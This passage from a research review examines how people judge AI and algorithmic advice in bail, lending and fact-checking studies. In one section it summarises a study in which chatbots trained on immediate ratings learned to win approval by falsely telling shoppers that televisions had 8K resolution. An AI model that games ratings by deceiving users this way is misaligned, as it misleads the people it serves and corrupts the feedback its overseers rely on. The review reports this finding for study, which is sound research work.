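| The algorithm alone | 0.197 | 0.177 |
| Someone who always answers 30% | 0.219 | 0.194 |

People who made their own prediction before seeing the algorithm's estimate scored best of the human groups in both tasks. Their advantage over people who saw the estimate straight away was statistically significant but small, at 0.008 for defendants and 0.011 for loans. For defendants, the people who predicted first did barely better than someone who answers 30% every time, and the algorithm alone beat every group of people.

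The update group's first answers in the table are surprisingly accurate. Participants gave these answers before seeing the algorithm's estimate for that case, but they did much better than people who never saw the algorithm's estimates and almost as well as people who had the estimate on the screen. Green and Chen think that seeing the algorithm's estimate after each prediction trained people to make better ones. If so, part of the benefit came from repeated exposure to good estimates and not from thinking independently.

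Another group saw the algorithm's estimate with each case and learned the true outcome after each prediction. They predicted less accurately than people who saw the same estimate but got no feedback, scoring 0.249 against 0.226 for defendants and 0.221 against 0.198 for loans (lower is better). After the first case, they answered 0% and 100% more often, apparently because they were trying to match outcomes that either happen or don't. This counts against the hypothesis that reviewers improve simply because predictions can be scored. However, forty cases is a short training period, and participants saw single outcomes instead of a summary of how often their 20% predictions came true.

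Predicting first also did not help people recognise bad advice. In the update condition, how far participants moved towards the algorithm's estimate was not reliably related to how good that estimate was. Participants who had seen the algorithm perform better tended to rate it as less accurate.

*Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (Noti and Chen, 2022) repeated the update condition with the same algorithm and defendants, as one of five conditions in an experiment with 1,096 people and 54,800 predictions. People in this condition again predicted more accurately than people without advice, with a Brier score of 0.230 against 0.281. No group saw the algorithm's estimate straight away, so the experiment didn't retest whether predicting before seeing the advice is better than predicting with it in view. A separate experiment on re-arrest found no clear difference between the two.

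Answering before seeing the AI's answer could protect people from over-relying on it, because they tend to stick to their first answer. Noti and Chen's participants moved only about a third of the way from their own estimate to the algorithm's. But this algorithm was better than they were, and sticking to a first answer also makes people discount good advice. It would help more where the AI is worse than the reviewer.

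The protection was also incomplete. Noti and Chen reanalysed the 2019 data and found that 36% of first predictions were closer to the outcome than the algorithm's estimate. In about a third of those cases, people made their prediction worse after seeing the estimate. These figures overstate how often people knew better than the algorithm, because someone who predicts 0% for every defendant will be closer to the outcome than a cautious algorithm whenever the defendant stays out of trouble, and much further from it otherwise.

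With repetition, people's first answers also stopped being independent of the algorithm. Noti and Chen's participants answered 0% in about a tenth of cases when they had no advice, and those answers were more accurate than their average. The algorithm never estimated 0%, and people in the update condition almost stopped answering 0%, even before they saw its estimate. If an organisation collects first answers as a check on its AI, reviewers may have learned to imitate the AI after a few weeks.

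The evidence on racial bias is mixed. When the algorithm's estimate was higher than people's own, participants in the 2019 experiment who saw it straight away moved halfway towards it for black defendants but only 12% of the way for white defendants, a gap of 38 percentage points. In the update condition, where people gave their own answer first, the gap was only 7 points. These gaps aren't directly comparable, because Green and Chen measured movement in the update condition from that first answer, which may already have been biased, and in the other conditions from the average answer of people without the algorithm. The distance between final answers and the algorithm's estimate doesn't depend on these starting points, and the racial gap in that distance also fell, from 2.3 points to 0.6. Noti and Chen did not find a racial gap in that distance in any condition.

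Noti and Chen also turned the predictions into decisions by treating any risk above 30% as high. In the update condition, black defendants were about 15 percentage points more likely to get a high-risk label than white defendants whose cases turned out the same way, compared with 9 points without advice. The algorithm's own gap was larger than the gap in any human condition, so people who learned from its estimates probably took on some of its disparity too.

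Reviewers can predict first only if they can look at a case without seeing the AI's answer. For example, a loan officer can read an application before seeing the AI's recommendation. This doesn't work for an AI-written essay, summary or line of code, because the AI's output is the case being reviewed.

### Seeing the AI's forecast of the outcome

An AI can also forecast the outcome of each choice. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues, 2022) tested this in a pilot study on lending. The study asked 121 people, who were not required to have any expertise, to accept or refuse 12 loan applications with an AI's recommendation, which was right for eight applications and wrong for four. One group saw only the recommendation. Another also saw the profit or loss, in dollars, that the AI predicted from lending and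 from not lending, and a third saw which features of an application most influenced the AI's recommendation.

| What people saw with the recommendation | Correct decisions | Wrong recommendations overridden |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 65.9% | 38.0% |
| Predicted profit or loss | 65.5% | 29.1% |
| Important features | 66.9% | 37.5% |

Accuracy barely differed between the groups. Someone who always followed the AI would have scored 66.7%. With predicted outcomes, people overrode fewer of the wrong recommendations but followed more of the right ones (about 84%, against 80% with no explanation). Under the bell-curve model, this mostly reflects a greater willingness to follow the AI, along with a slightly worse ability to tell right recommendations from wrong ones. The difference in overriding wrong recommendations could be due to chance (*p* = 0.14), which is unsurprising with about 40 people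 per group and four wrong recommendations per person.

Forecasts made people follow the AI more often, mainly when they predicted a loss. When the AI predicted that a loan would lose money, people followed its recommendation about 81% of the time, compared with 71% for people who saw no forecast. The researchers had expected this from prospect theory, which holds that people weigh losses more heavily than equal gains.

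The same model produced the forecast and the recommendation, and it recommended whichever option had the higher forecast payoff. When the recommendation was wrong, the dollar figures were wrong in the same direction, so they gave people no independent check on it. The consequence statements in the experiment on agent approvals were always correct, which may be why they seemed to help. A forecast is more useful to a reviewer when it comes from a different source than the proposal.

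### How an AI can shape the prediction it is judged by

A reviewer who predicts how well an AI's output will work often relies on what the AI has written about it. The AI can then get a more favorable prediction by improving the output or by making the same output look more promising. If developers train the AI on reviewers' judgments, the training will reward both.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, studied this problem in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard method in which developers train a model to produce answers that people rate highly. People usually give the rating straight after a conversation, before they know how the advice worked out, so it contains an implicit prediction of how well things will turn out for the user. That prediction depends on what the user believes after talking to the AI. Because the AI's words help to form those beliefs,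 the AI can raise the rating without improving the outcome.

The researchers' alternative is to have a second model simulate what the user would probably do and what would follow, then show the evaluator the result before asking for a rating. The simulation may contain mistakes, but as long as it doesn't draw on what the AI told the user, the AI can't improve its rating by making false promises.

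One study trained shopping chatbots on either immediate ratings or hindsight ratings. A simulated customer wanted a product with a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and could learn about the products only by asking the chatbot. Buying a product without the feature scored −1, and buying nothing scored 0. Buying one with the feature scored up to 1, and the cheapest such product scored highest. With immediate ratings, customer satisfaction rose during training while the purchase score fell below zero. In one example, the chatbot trained on immediate ratings claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did, while the one trained on hindsight ratings told the customer that none of the televisions had it.

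Another language model gave the ratings used in this training, so the results don't directly show how training on human ratings would have turned out. The researchers then had 200 people use the trained chatbots. Participants decided whether to buy a product, then rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirements, and everyone gave a second rating.

| Chatbot trained on | Rating before the outcome (1–5) | Rating after the outcome (1–5) | True value to the customer | Buyers' regret rate |
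|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Hindsight ratings | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

Before they knew the outcome, people rated the two chatbots almost equally. These early ratings did not correlate significantly with how well people did when they used the chatbot trained on immediate ratings, but they did when people used the other chatbot. The researchers assigned people to the chatbots at random, so the difference probably came from what each chatbot's training rewarded rather than from who rated them.

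Participants rated their satisfaction rather than giving probabilities, but they would have used the same beliefs to answer a question such as "How likely is this product to meet your needs?" Someone who believed the false claim about 8K resolution would have given a high probability. Asking for a prediction would have made the error easier to measure later, because an organisation could compare the stated probabilities with what buyers received, but it would not have prevented the purchase. Reviewers need evidence that the AI doesn't control, such as the manufacturer's specification, and these customers had none.

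Liang and colleagues improved the feedback by collecting ratings in hindsight, so evaluators no longer had to predict the outcome. This is only possible when somebody can observe or simulate the outcome before the judgment is due.

### Combining human and AI judgments by rule

If people can't tell when to follow an AI, they could use a fixed rule instead. Berger and colleagues tested one in which a person and an AI judge a case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. Otherwise, a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer breaks the tie. The researchers simulated this rule with the human judgments in their ten datasets and compared it with the usual arrangement, in which one person sees the AI's advice and makes the final decision.

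The rule was more accurate in every dataset, by 4.45 percentage points overall. It needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, so some of the gain comes from extra human labour. It worked mainly because people resist advice that contradicts them. When the AI disagreed with the first person and was right, the independent second person agreed with the AI 71% of the time. People who saw the AI's advice switched to it about half as often.

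When the AI was wrong, which is when review matters most, the rule was about 12 points less accurate than a person with advice. This is because people and AI systems often make the same mistakes, and the rule lets an error that both make through without further checks. When the AI was right, the rule was about 10 points more accurate. The AI was right 77% of the time, so out of 100 cases the rule would overrule about 8 fewer correct answers and let through nearly 3 more wrong ones. If letting a wrong answer through is more than about three times as bad as overruling a correct one, a person with advice is the better choice despite being less accurate overall.

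Combining judgments also helps only if the human ones are accurate enough. In the dataset on fake hotel reviews, people were right 51% of the time and the AI 87%. If their errors were independent, the rule would be right only about 70% of the time, since the tie-breaker would do little better than chance. Berger and colleagues combined only yes-or-no answers, even in the re-arrest dataset, where people had also given probabilities, so their results don't show whether probabilities would have worked better.

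Noti and Chen trained software on people's earlier probability predictions to guess when an algorithm's estimate would be closer to the outcome than the person's own. In one condition, participants stated a risk and then saw the algorithm's estimate only if the software expected it to help, which was in 37% of cases. Their Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.219, compared with 0.230 in the update condition, where participants always saw the estimate. When they saw the estimate, they moved about 81% of the way towards it, compared with 32% in the update condition. Noti and Chen suggest that people take advice more seriously when it is rare.

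The human estimate was useful here as an input, because it determined when the software gave advice. With 30% as the cut-off for high risk, discrimination rose from about 0.5 in the update condition to about 0.7. The share of harmless defendants labelled high-risk fell from 38% to 23%, but the share of risky defendants labelled low-risk rose from 42% to 51%. At this cut-off, the selective advice is worse if missing a risky defendant is more than about three times as bad as wrongly rejecting a harmless one, although a lower cut-off might catch some of those missed. The algorithm alone still had a better Brier score, 0.199, than the people it advised.

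*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) identifies more precisely when a human estimate is useful. In the first stage of the experiment, 1,501 people in the United States each checked 30 factual statements from Wikipedia, about two-thirds of them true. For each statement, they saw GPT-4o's probability that it was true, which the researchers had adjusted to match how often such statements were true. Participants could search the web, then gave their own probability on a slider. The researchers counted anything above 50% as a verdict of "true", so the design combines a prediction question with a fixed rule for turning the answer into a verdict.

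People were right 73.5% of the time, almost the same as the 73.3% they would have scored by copying the AI. They did better than the AI when its probability was between about 33% and 69%. At 50%, where following the AI is no better than guessing, they were right 62% of the time. When the AI was more confident, with a probability outside that range, they did worse than if they had copied it.

Participants went wrong mainly by trusting their own findings too much. Of the statements they called certainly false, 29% were true. The researchers estimated that participants gave the AI's probability about the right weight but gave their own information too much. Participants also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI rated it certain to be true than when the AI gave it a 50% chance, but this did little to reduce the quality of their information.

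These results suggested letting the AI decide when it is confident and leaving uncertain cases to people. *A Sufficient Statistic for Designing and Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) used data from the first stage to predict the accuracy of five arrangements, then tested those predictions on new participants in a preregistered experiment. Every prediction was within 1.6 percentage points of the measured accuracy.

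| Who decides | Does the person see the AI's probability? | Predicted accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People, on every statement | No | 67.3% |
| People, on every statement | Yes | 73.5% |
| AI when confident, people otherwise | No | 74.8% |
| AI when confident, people otherwise | Yes | 75.1% |

Dividing the cases by the AI's confidence produced nearly all of the gain over having the AI decide everything. Showing people the AI's probability on the uncertain cases added only 0.3 points, which was not distinguishable from zero in the second stage. The researchers also calculated that an ideal rule using both the AI's probability and the person's for every statement would be hardly more accurate than the method in the last row of the table. So people's judgments were valuable on the uncertain statements, but collecting their probabilities on the others and combining them with the AI's would have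 added almost no accuracy.

Agarwal and colleagues then estimated what would happen if GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, replaced GPT-4o. Under the best rule, people would still judge some statements, but far fewer, and accuracy would be only negligibly higher than if the AI decided everything. They calculated this from the first-stage data without running a new experiment, assuming that people would be as accurate as before at any given level of AI confidence. The few statements on which a stronger model is unsure might be harder for people too, in which case people would improve accuracy even less.

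## Pretrial release and loans: one group predicts, another decides

Green and Chen (2021), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, had some people predict outcomes and others make decisions about the same cases. None of the experiments on AI advice described so far did this. Green and Chen recruited 2,140 people in the United States online, without requiring legal or lending expertise. Of these, 1,040 judged criminal defendants awaiting trial and 1,100 judged applications for home-improvement loans, presented as government loans for people who struggle to borrow from banks. The cases came from real records, so the researchers knew whether each defendant, once released, had missed a court date or been arrested again, and whether each borrower had defaulted.

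### The two-stage model

Green and Chen divide a decision into two stages. A judge or loan officer first estimates the risk, then weighs it against other aims, such as a defendant's liberty or support for poorer households. Governments that give officials an algorithm's risk score usually assume that the score affects only the first stage. If it also leads officials to give risk more weight, it changes public policy without anyone having chosen to.

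If judges detain more people after receiving a score, their decisions alone can't show whether they believe defendants are more dangerous or have become less willing to accept the same danger. Asking each person for both a risk estimate and a decision would be the simplest way to find out, but Green and Chen rejected this because a question about risk would itself make people think more about risk when deciding, whether or not they saw a score.

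The researchers used separate groups to predict and to decide. A quarter of participants estimated the risk for 40 people each, in steps of 10 percentage points. The rest made a yes-or-no decision about 30 people each, either whether to release a defendant or whether to approve a loan. Half of the participants saw the algorithm's risk score with each case. Each of the 300 defendants and 300 loan applicants received about 18 estimates with the score and 18 without. The researchers used the average of those estimates as a proxy for what the deciders believed.

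Green and Chen kept the groups apart because earlier research had found that prompting people, including finance professionals, to think about risk made them less willing to take it. They did not test this with a group that answered both questions. If they are right, a reviewer who must estimate the chance of harm before approving an AI's action will reject more often. This would change the reviewer's threshold for approval but would not necessarily make the reviewer better at telling harmful actions from safe ones.

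### Better predictions, but not fewer refusals

The table shows the main results. Brier scores are one minus the figures that Green and Chen report, so lower is better.

| | Defendants, no score | Defendants, score shown | Loans, no score | Loans, score shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average predicted risk | 40.6% | 38.9% | 38.5% | 24.3% |
| Actual share of bad outcomes | 36.0% | 36.0% | 15.3% | 15.3% |
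| Brier score of predictions | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| Detained or refused | 44.5% | 42.1% | 22.1% | 23.1% |
| Decisions that matched the outcome | 56.7% | 58.4% | 72.2% | 70.5% |

Seeing the score improved people's predictions in both settings, but they were still poor. Someone who always predicted the base rate would have scored 0.23 for defendants and 0.13 for loans. The decisions look no better by this standard, since releasing every defendant would have matched the outcome 64% of the time and approving every loan 84.7% of the time.

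These figures don't show whether the predictors or the deciders judged the cases better, because Green and Chen don't report what errors the predictions would have produced under a fixed threshold. That comparison would have come close to testing this report's question, although the participants were judging people, not AI outputs. *Decoupling Judgment and Decision Making* (2023) compared the accuracy of 146 people who did a judgment task with that of 155 others who did a decision task, and found suggestive evidence that the decisions were more accurate.

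For loans, the score lowered predicted risk by 14 percentage points, but the deciders refused about as many applicants as before. To explain this, Green and Chen estimated how the chance of detention or refusal rose with predicted risk.

The score made decisions about defendants follow predicted risk more closely. Each 10-point rise in predicted risk multiplied the odds of detention by 1.82 without the score and by 2.39 with it. With the score, a defendant with a predicted risk of 30% was less likely to be detained (22% instead of 28%), and one with a predicted risk of 60% was more likely to be (79% instead of 70%). The risk at which detention became more likely than release barely changed, from about 46% to about 45%, so the deciders kept roughly the same threshold but applied it more consistently.

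For loans, the threshold itself appeared to fall. With the score, the chance of refusal at a predicted risk of 30% rose from 9% to 19%, and it rose at every other level of risk too. Refusal became more likely than approval at a risk of about 69% without the score and about 53% with it. By the formula for the best threshold, 69% is right if refusing a good borrower is a little over twice as bad as lending to one who defaults, and 53% is right if the two errors are about equally bad.

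Green and Chen then used simulations to separate the effect of this change in weighing from that of better predictions. Without the score, the refusal rate for loan applicants was 22.2%. If the score had changed only people's predictions, the rate would have fallen to 14.9%. With the change in weighing as well, it was 23.2%. The change in weighing therefore added 8.3 percentage points, which more than offset the 7.3-point drop from better predictions and left refusals one point higher than without the score.

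The change in weighing widened the gap in detention rates between Black and white defendants from 5.6 to 7.5 points. Detention fell for both groups, by 4.9 points for white defendants and 3.0 points for Black defendants. Black defendants in the data had more recorded arrests and missed court dates after release, so decisions that follow risk more closely will tend to widen the gap. A fixed rule follows risk as closely as possible, so having people predict and a fixed rule decide could widen such a gap even if it reduced errors.

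### Did the deciders believe what the predictors said?

These conclusions about weighing all depend on the predictors' averages being a good guide to the deciders' beliefs. The two groups differed in pay as well as in the question they were asked. Everyone received $3, but only the predictors could earn a bonus of up to $1 for accuracy, which gave them an extra reason to study the algorithm's score and move towards it.

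The loan result could also come from how people use numbers. Without the score, predictors put the average risk of default at 38.5%, more than twice the true rate, perhaps because they didn't know how often borrowers default. Seeing the algorithm's lower percentages would correct that overestimate. But a decider who refuses the applicants who look worst doesn't need to know the typical default rate, so the same correction might not change the decisions. The deciders would then have refused as many applicants as before without becoming more afraid of risk.

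Green and Chen argue against the idea that the predictors and the deciders held different beliefs. Showing the score lowered the predicted risk of some applicants, yet almost half of these applicants were refused more often when deciders saw it. It seems implausible that the score lowered the predictors' estimates for these people while raising the deciders'. However, each applicant received only about 40 decisions with the score and 40 without, so chance alone would typically shift an applicant's refusal rate by about nine points. Even if the score had no effect on the deciders, about half of the applicants would have been refused more often when it was shown.

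The closer link between risk and detention has a similar alternative explanation. People who don't see a score may disagree widely about a defendant's risk, so their average estimate may be far from what any one decider believes. This flattens the measured relationship between risk and decisions. If seeing a score makes people's estimates more alike, the relationship will look steeper even if nobody weighs risk differently. The study could have tested both explanations by asking the deciders for their estimates after they had made all their decisions. This would not have prompted them to think about risk beforehand, though some might have adjusted their estimates to justify their choices.

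Deciders who had seen the score reported slightly less support for basing decisions on risk than those who hadn't. Green and Chen conclude that people didn't notice the change in their own behaviour, but we would expect the same answers if the way they weighed risk had not changed.

The loan predictions show a danger in applying a fixed rule to people's predictions. When people predicted without the score, a rule that refused anyone with a predicted risk above 30% would have refused the average applicant, whereas the deciders refused only 22% of applicants. Reviewers who have never been told the base rate can make sensible decisions and still give probabilities far too high for a fixed rule to use.

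### Racial bias in the predictions themselves

Separating prediction from decision doesn't remove bias if the predictions are biased. In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) had 554 people each estimate the risk for 25 defendants, with or without an algorithm's score. For each defendant, they measured how far seeing the score moved people's estimates towards it, as a fraction of the gap between them. For example, if people who don't see the score estimate 30%, the score is 40%, and people who see it estimate 37%, the score's influence is 0.7.

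When the score was higher than people's own estimates, its influence was 25.9% stronger for Black defendants than for white defendants (0.68 versus 0.54), but when it was lower, its influence was the same for both groups. The researchers called this a disparate interaction, meaning that the same score can affect people's judgments of two defendants differently.

Seeing a higher score raised the average estimate by 7.5 percentage points for Black defendants and 6.3 for white defendants, a small difference that was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.076). The score had a stronger influence on estimates for Black defendants only where it was about 10 points above people's own estimates. It improved accuracy by a similar proportion for both groups.

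Participants also gave estimates above the algorithm's score for 30% of Black defendants and 22% of white defendants. Race did not predict these higher estimates once the researchers controlled for other characteristics, such as prior arrests and convictions. The algorithm had already used arrests and convictions, so participants who raised their estimates because of them were counting them twice. A reviewer could make this mistake without hostility towards any group, and telling reviewers which facts a score already includes might make it less common.

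Green and Chen again reported racial bias in their second 2019 experiment, in which some people predicted before seeing the score. Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton reported in *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions* (2021) that they could not replicate the effect. This doesn't prove that the original result was a fluke, because their study used different cases (people sentenced in Pennsylvania) and a different kind of algorithm. Theirs included race as an input, since versions without it overestimated the risk for white offenders relative to Black offenders. Noti and Chen repeated part of the second experiment and found no racial gap in how closely people followed the score. *Do I Look Like a Criminal?* (2020) also describes a study in which people predicted without an algorithm's advice, and race did not appear to affect their predictions. The evidence is too mixed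 to assume that asking for predictions will either create this bias or prevent it.

### Decisions with more than one aim

Scoring decisions against outcomes may be unfair to the deciders, because only the predictors were trying to match the outcome. Someone can believe that a defendant has a 50% chance of missing court and still release them because they would lose their job if jailed. That decision isn't a mistake just because the defendant then misses court. Green and Chen put "accuracy" in quotation marks when they apply it to decisions, because participants making decisions were told to consider other aims as well as risk.

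Real judges consider other aims too. Fogliato and colleagues found that sentencing decisions depended on the seriousness of the crime as well as the likelihood of re-arrest. The same study found that even when people are asked only about re-arrest, their yes-or-no answers can be inconsistent with the probabilities they give.

A judge's decision doesn't reveal the judge's prediction, because the judge may also care about things the researcher hasn't measured. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, call this the omitted payoff problem. One way to reduce it is to study decisions in which the law allows judges to consider only risk. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi discuss research on pretrial judges who could consider only whether a defendant would flee or be rearrested. These judges released defendants with an estimated risk of 75% almost as often as those with a risk of 48%. Among high-risk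 defendants, they were most likely to release those whose current charge was minor. In simulations, an algorithm could have reduced crime by up to 24.7%, or jailing by up to 41.9%.

Other legitimate aims can't easily explain errors like these, so asking people to predict outcomes, then using a fixed rule to turn their predictions into decisions, might reduce such errors. Where other aims matter, the rule has to include them or let someone override it.

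A risk estimate can also be incomplete when the only aim is to prevent harm. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Triage Score* that a typical risk score predicts what will happen if nobody intervenes, but not what an intervention would change. Suppose one defendant has a 40% risk of re-arrest with or without cash bail, while another has a 20% risk that bail would reduce to 5%. A rule based on risk without bail would impose bail on the first defendant before the second, even though bail would lower only the second defendant's risk.

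The threshold formula used so far holds only if rejecting an output removes the risk. If rejection only reduces the probability of harm from *p* to *q*, its benefit is (*p* − *q*) × *M*, where *M* is the size of the harm. Reviewers would then have to predict both probabilities. Predicting *q* matters little when blocking an AI agent from deleting records keeps them safe, but more if the blocked agent is likely to do the same damage another way.

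### Judges and caseworkers with risk scores

We may not learn much about professionals from the experiments with online participants. *Crowdworkers Are Not Judges* argues that studies in which members of the public read short case descriptions are a poor guide to how judges use risk scores. The field studies involve professionals, but they test the effect of giving them a prediction instead of asking them for one.

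In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed a randomised trial of 1,891 bail decisions in Dane County, Wisconsin. In about half of the cases, the judge received the Public Safety Assessment, which scores a defendant's risk of missing court or committing a new crime and leads to a recommendation about bail. Decisions matched the recommendation in 75.5% of cases when the judge saw it and 69.9% when the judge didn't. The judges' error rates did not significantly improve. Always following the recommendation would generally have done worse, because it would have imposed cash bail on more people who would not have offended.

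In Utah, Imai and colleagues ran a larger trial of the same tool, with 9,855 cases in their analysis. The judges were harsher than the tool. When it recommended release without cash bail, they imposed bail or detention about 80% of the time if they hadn't seen the recommendation and about 72% if they had. With the tool, releases without bail rose overall from about 18% to 24%. Re-arrests within two years were about 16% without the tool and 17% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The tool made judges more lenient, but these figures don't show that it made them better at telling who would be rearrested.

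Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from their review that risk scores have had at most modest effects on judges' decisions, partly because judges often override them. In Virginia, overrides were associated with longer sentences for Black defendants, and the scores' influence declined over time.

Scores can also affect groups of defendants differently. *The role of risk assessment instruments and algorithms in criminal justice* describes an experiment in which 340 judges each sentenced a fictional defendant. Risk information made them less likely to jail a relatively affluent defendant and more likely to jail a relatively poor one in an otherwise identical case. Like the field trials, this experiment can't separate a change in the judges' beliefs from a change in how they weighed risk.

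*Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, found that when workers had no algorithm, Black children with below-median predicted risk were 60 percentage points more likely to be investigated than other children with similar risk. Giving workers access to the algorithm reduced this gap. The study included only 170 Black children, so the size of the reduction is uncertain.

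## The same people asked for a probability and for a yes or no

Because Green and Chen asked different people to predict and to decide, they had to guess what the deciders believed. Fogliato and colleagues asked each of their 531 participants, recruited online in the United States, two questions about every case. Participants read a short description of an offender sentenced in Pennsylvania, used a slider to give the probability of re-arrest within three years of release, and then answered yes or no to whether the person had been re-arrested. Both answers are predictions, so the study has no approval question and compares only two forms of prediction. But the yes-or-no answer resembles an approval in that people have to decide how much risk is enough for a "yes".

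Each participant judged 40 offenders. After each of the first 14, they learned what had happened. For the rest, they saw an algorithm's risk estimate. About half gave both answers before seeing the estimate and could then revise them. The study collected 28,015 pairs of answers, counting revisions. Participants received $1.50 and could earn up to $5 more for accuracy on 25 of the cases. The bonus depended on the yes-or-no answer in 12 of these cases and on the Brier score of the probability in the other 13. Under this scheme, people earn most by answering "yes" whenever they believe the probability is above 50%.

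### The gap between the two answers

Participants predicted re-arrest in 26% of the cases where they had put its probability below 50%. They answered "no" despite giving a probability above 50% in only 9% of cases. About a third of participants always answered "yes" above 50% and "no" below it. Most had no consistent cut-off, so the same person might answer "yes" at 35% and "no" at 45%.

Fogliato and colleagues suggest several reasons for the mismatch, including a poor grasp of probability, haste, and a feeling that missing a re-arrest is worse than wrongly predicting one. Haste explains only part of it, because the mismatch was most common among the fastest answers but also occurred among slower ones. Another possible reason is probability matching, a known habit in which people predict a 40% event about 40% of the time instead of never. Consistent with this, participants who put the risk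 between 40% and 49% answered "yes" 44% of the time. But when they put it between 51% and 60%, they answered "yes" 91% of the time, much more often than matching would produce. A greater dislike of missed re-arrests explains both figures better, even though both errors affected the bonus equally.

The researchers found the same gap in a pilot with 50 people, who received a flat $10 and chose from ten broad probability bands. Professionals show the gap too. In Milkov's *Forecasting Abilities of Individual Petroleum Explorers*, 104 explorers forecast the results of exploration wells, and their yes-or-no forecasts were only slightly better than guessing. Park, Windschitl and colleagues note in *People Express More Bias in Their Predictions than in Their Likelihood Judgments* (2023) that many experts in Milkov's research predicted success for wells to which they gave less than a 30% chance. A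 well with a 30% chance of oil can be worth drilling, so some of these experts may have answered whether to drill instead of whether they would find oil.

People's cut-offs may also change as they work through a series of predictions. Barnea and a co-author found in six preregistered studies, with 7,955 people in total, that people forecast improbable outcomes more often later in the series.

Fogliato and colleagues put both questions on the same page, with the probability first. This layout probably made the answers more consistent than answers from two separate groups would have been, so the true gap may be larger. It also means the study can't show whether stating a probability changed anyone's yes-or-no answer.

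### Different errors, equal skill

An organisation that wanted verdicts could ignore the yes-or-no answers and apply a fixed cut-off to the probabilities. Fogliato and colleagues tried this with a cut-off of 50%, leaving out cases where people had answered exactly 50%. The converted probabilities were right 59.2% of the time and the yes-or-no answers 57.6%, a difference that did not pass the study's strict test of significance. The balance of errors changed much more. Among offenders who were not rearrested, the share wrongly predicted to be rearrested fell from 49.2% with yes-or-no answers to 40.8% with converted probabilities. Among those who were rearrested, the share that people missed rose from 32% to 40.4%.

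Under the bell-curve model, discrimination was about 0.48 for the converted probabilities and 0.49 for the yes-or-no answers. The rule therefore moved the threshold without making anyone better at telling the two groups of offenders apart. The table applies these error rates to 1,000 offenders, of whom 420 are rearrested, the same rate as in the study. Two of its columns total the harm from errors. One treats a missed rearrest as three times as bad as a false alarm (a predicted rearrest that doesn't happen), and the other treats a false alarm as twice as bad as a miss.

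| Method | Missed re-arrests | False alarms | Cost if a miss is three times as bad | Cost if a false alarm is twice as bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no answers | 134 | 285 | 687 | 704 |
| Probabilities cut at 50% | 170 | 237 | 747 | 644 |
| Always "yes" | 0 | 580 | 580 | 1,160 |
| Always "no" | 420 | 0 | 1,260 | 420 |

The yes-or-no answers are better when a miss is three times as bad as a false alarm, and the converted probabilities are better when a false alarm is twice as bad as a miss. The two methods do equally well when a miss is about 1.4 times as bad as a false alarm. But with either of the first two weightings, giving the same answer for everyone does better than both methods, because the participants were so poor at telling positive cases from negative ones.

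With probabilities, an organisation could instead choose a cut-off based on how bad it considers each kind of error. If a miss is three times as bad as a false alarm and the probabilities are well calibrated, that cut-off is 25%. Under the bell-curve model, the best possible cut-off would reduce the weighted errors from 687 to about 570, but it would predict re-arrest for more than nine offenders in ten, which is almost the same as always answering "yes".

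Choosing a cut-off is harder when people's probabilities are too high. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (Lin, Jung and colleagues, 2020) collected only probabilities and converted them to yes-or-no answers with a 50% cut-off. Its participants were right 64% of the time about defendants from an earlier study by Dressel and Farid, 48% of whom were rearrested. Participants in the earlier study, who answered yes or no, were right 62% of the time. This agrees with the finding that the format makes little difference to accuracy, although the two studies recruited different people and the 64% is based on only the last 10 of each person's 50 answers.

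The conversion worked badly when the bad outcome was rare. In another set of cases, 11% of defendants were rearrested for a violent crime, so always answering "no" would have been right 89% of the time. People who received no feedback were right only 60% of the time, despite repeated reminders of the base rate. Most AI outputs are harmless, so reviewers of AI could easily make the same mistake. With feedback after each case, accuracy rose to 83%. Feedback had worsened Brier scores in Green and Chen's experiment, apparently by pushing people towards 0% and 100%, but once a rule turns answers into "no" or "yes", an extreme wrong answer counts no more than a moderate one.

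It's unclear whether converting probabilities into yes-or-no predictions would reduce racial bias. In the Pennsylvania study, people wrongly predicted rearrest for 61% of the Black offenders who weren't rearrested, against 47% of the white offenders who weren't. They failed to predict 21% of rearrests among Black offenders and 39% among white offenders. But when people stated a probability of 50% or more, Black offenders were rearrested more often than white offenders given the same probability, so the stated probabilities exaggerated white offenders' risk more. The participants' answers therefore look biased against Black offenders when judged by error rates, and against white offenders when stated probabilities are compared with actual rearrests. Fogliato and colleagues don't report error rates by race for the converted predictions.

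Re-arrest is also a biased measure of offending if police are more likely to arrest Black people for the same conduct. Someone who predicts re-arrest perfectly would then overstate how often Black offenders commit new crimes relative to white offenders. Scoring predictions against recorded outcomes can't reveal this error, because the records have the same bias.

### Asking what will happen and asking what is likely

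People who want a particular outcome answer differently depending on whether they are asked what will happen or how likely it is. Park and colleagues assigned each of 269 students a basketball team, promised them a candy bar if it won, and showed them most of a close game. Of the students asked which team would win, 75% named their own, compared with 49% of those asked which team was more likely to win. Both groups chose between the same two teams, so the difference can't come from one group having a finer scale for its answers.

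The researchers found the same pattern in a preregistered experiment on an endurance race. Of the participants asked who would win, 82% named their assigned athlete, compared with 68% of those asked who was more likely to win and 65% of those who answered that second question on a six-point scale. The wording affected answers only among people whose athlete was behind. Park and colleagues think people treat a request for a prediction partly as an invitation to give a hunch, which leaves more room for wishful thinking.

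A programmer who wants an AI agent to finish a job also has a preferred outcome, so they may answer "How likely is this command to delete a file you need?" less hopefully than "Will this command delete a file you need?" Nobody in these experiments had to approve anything, so the experiments don't show whether either question is better than asking someone to approve or reject.

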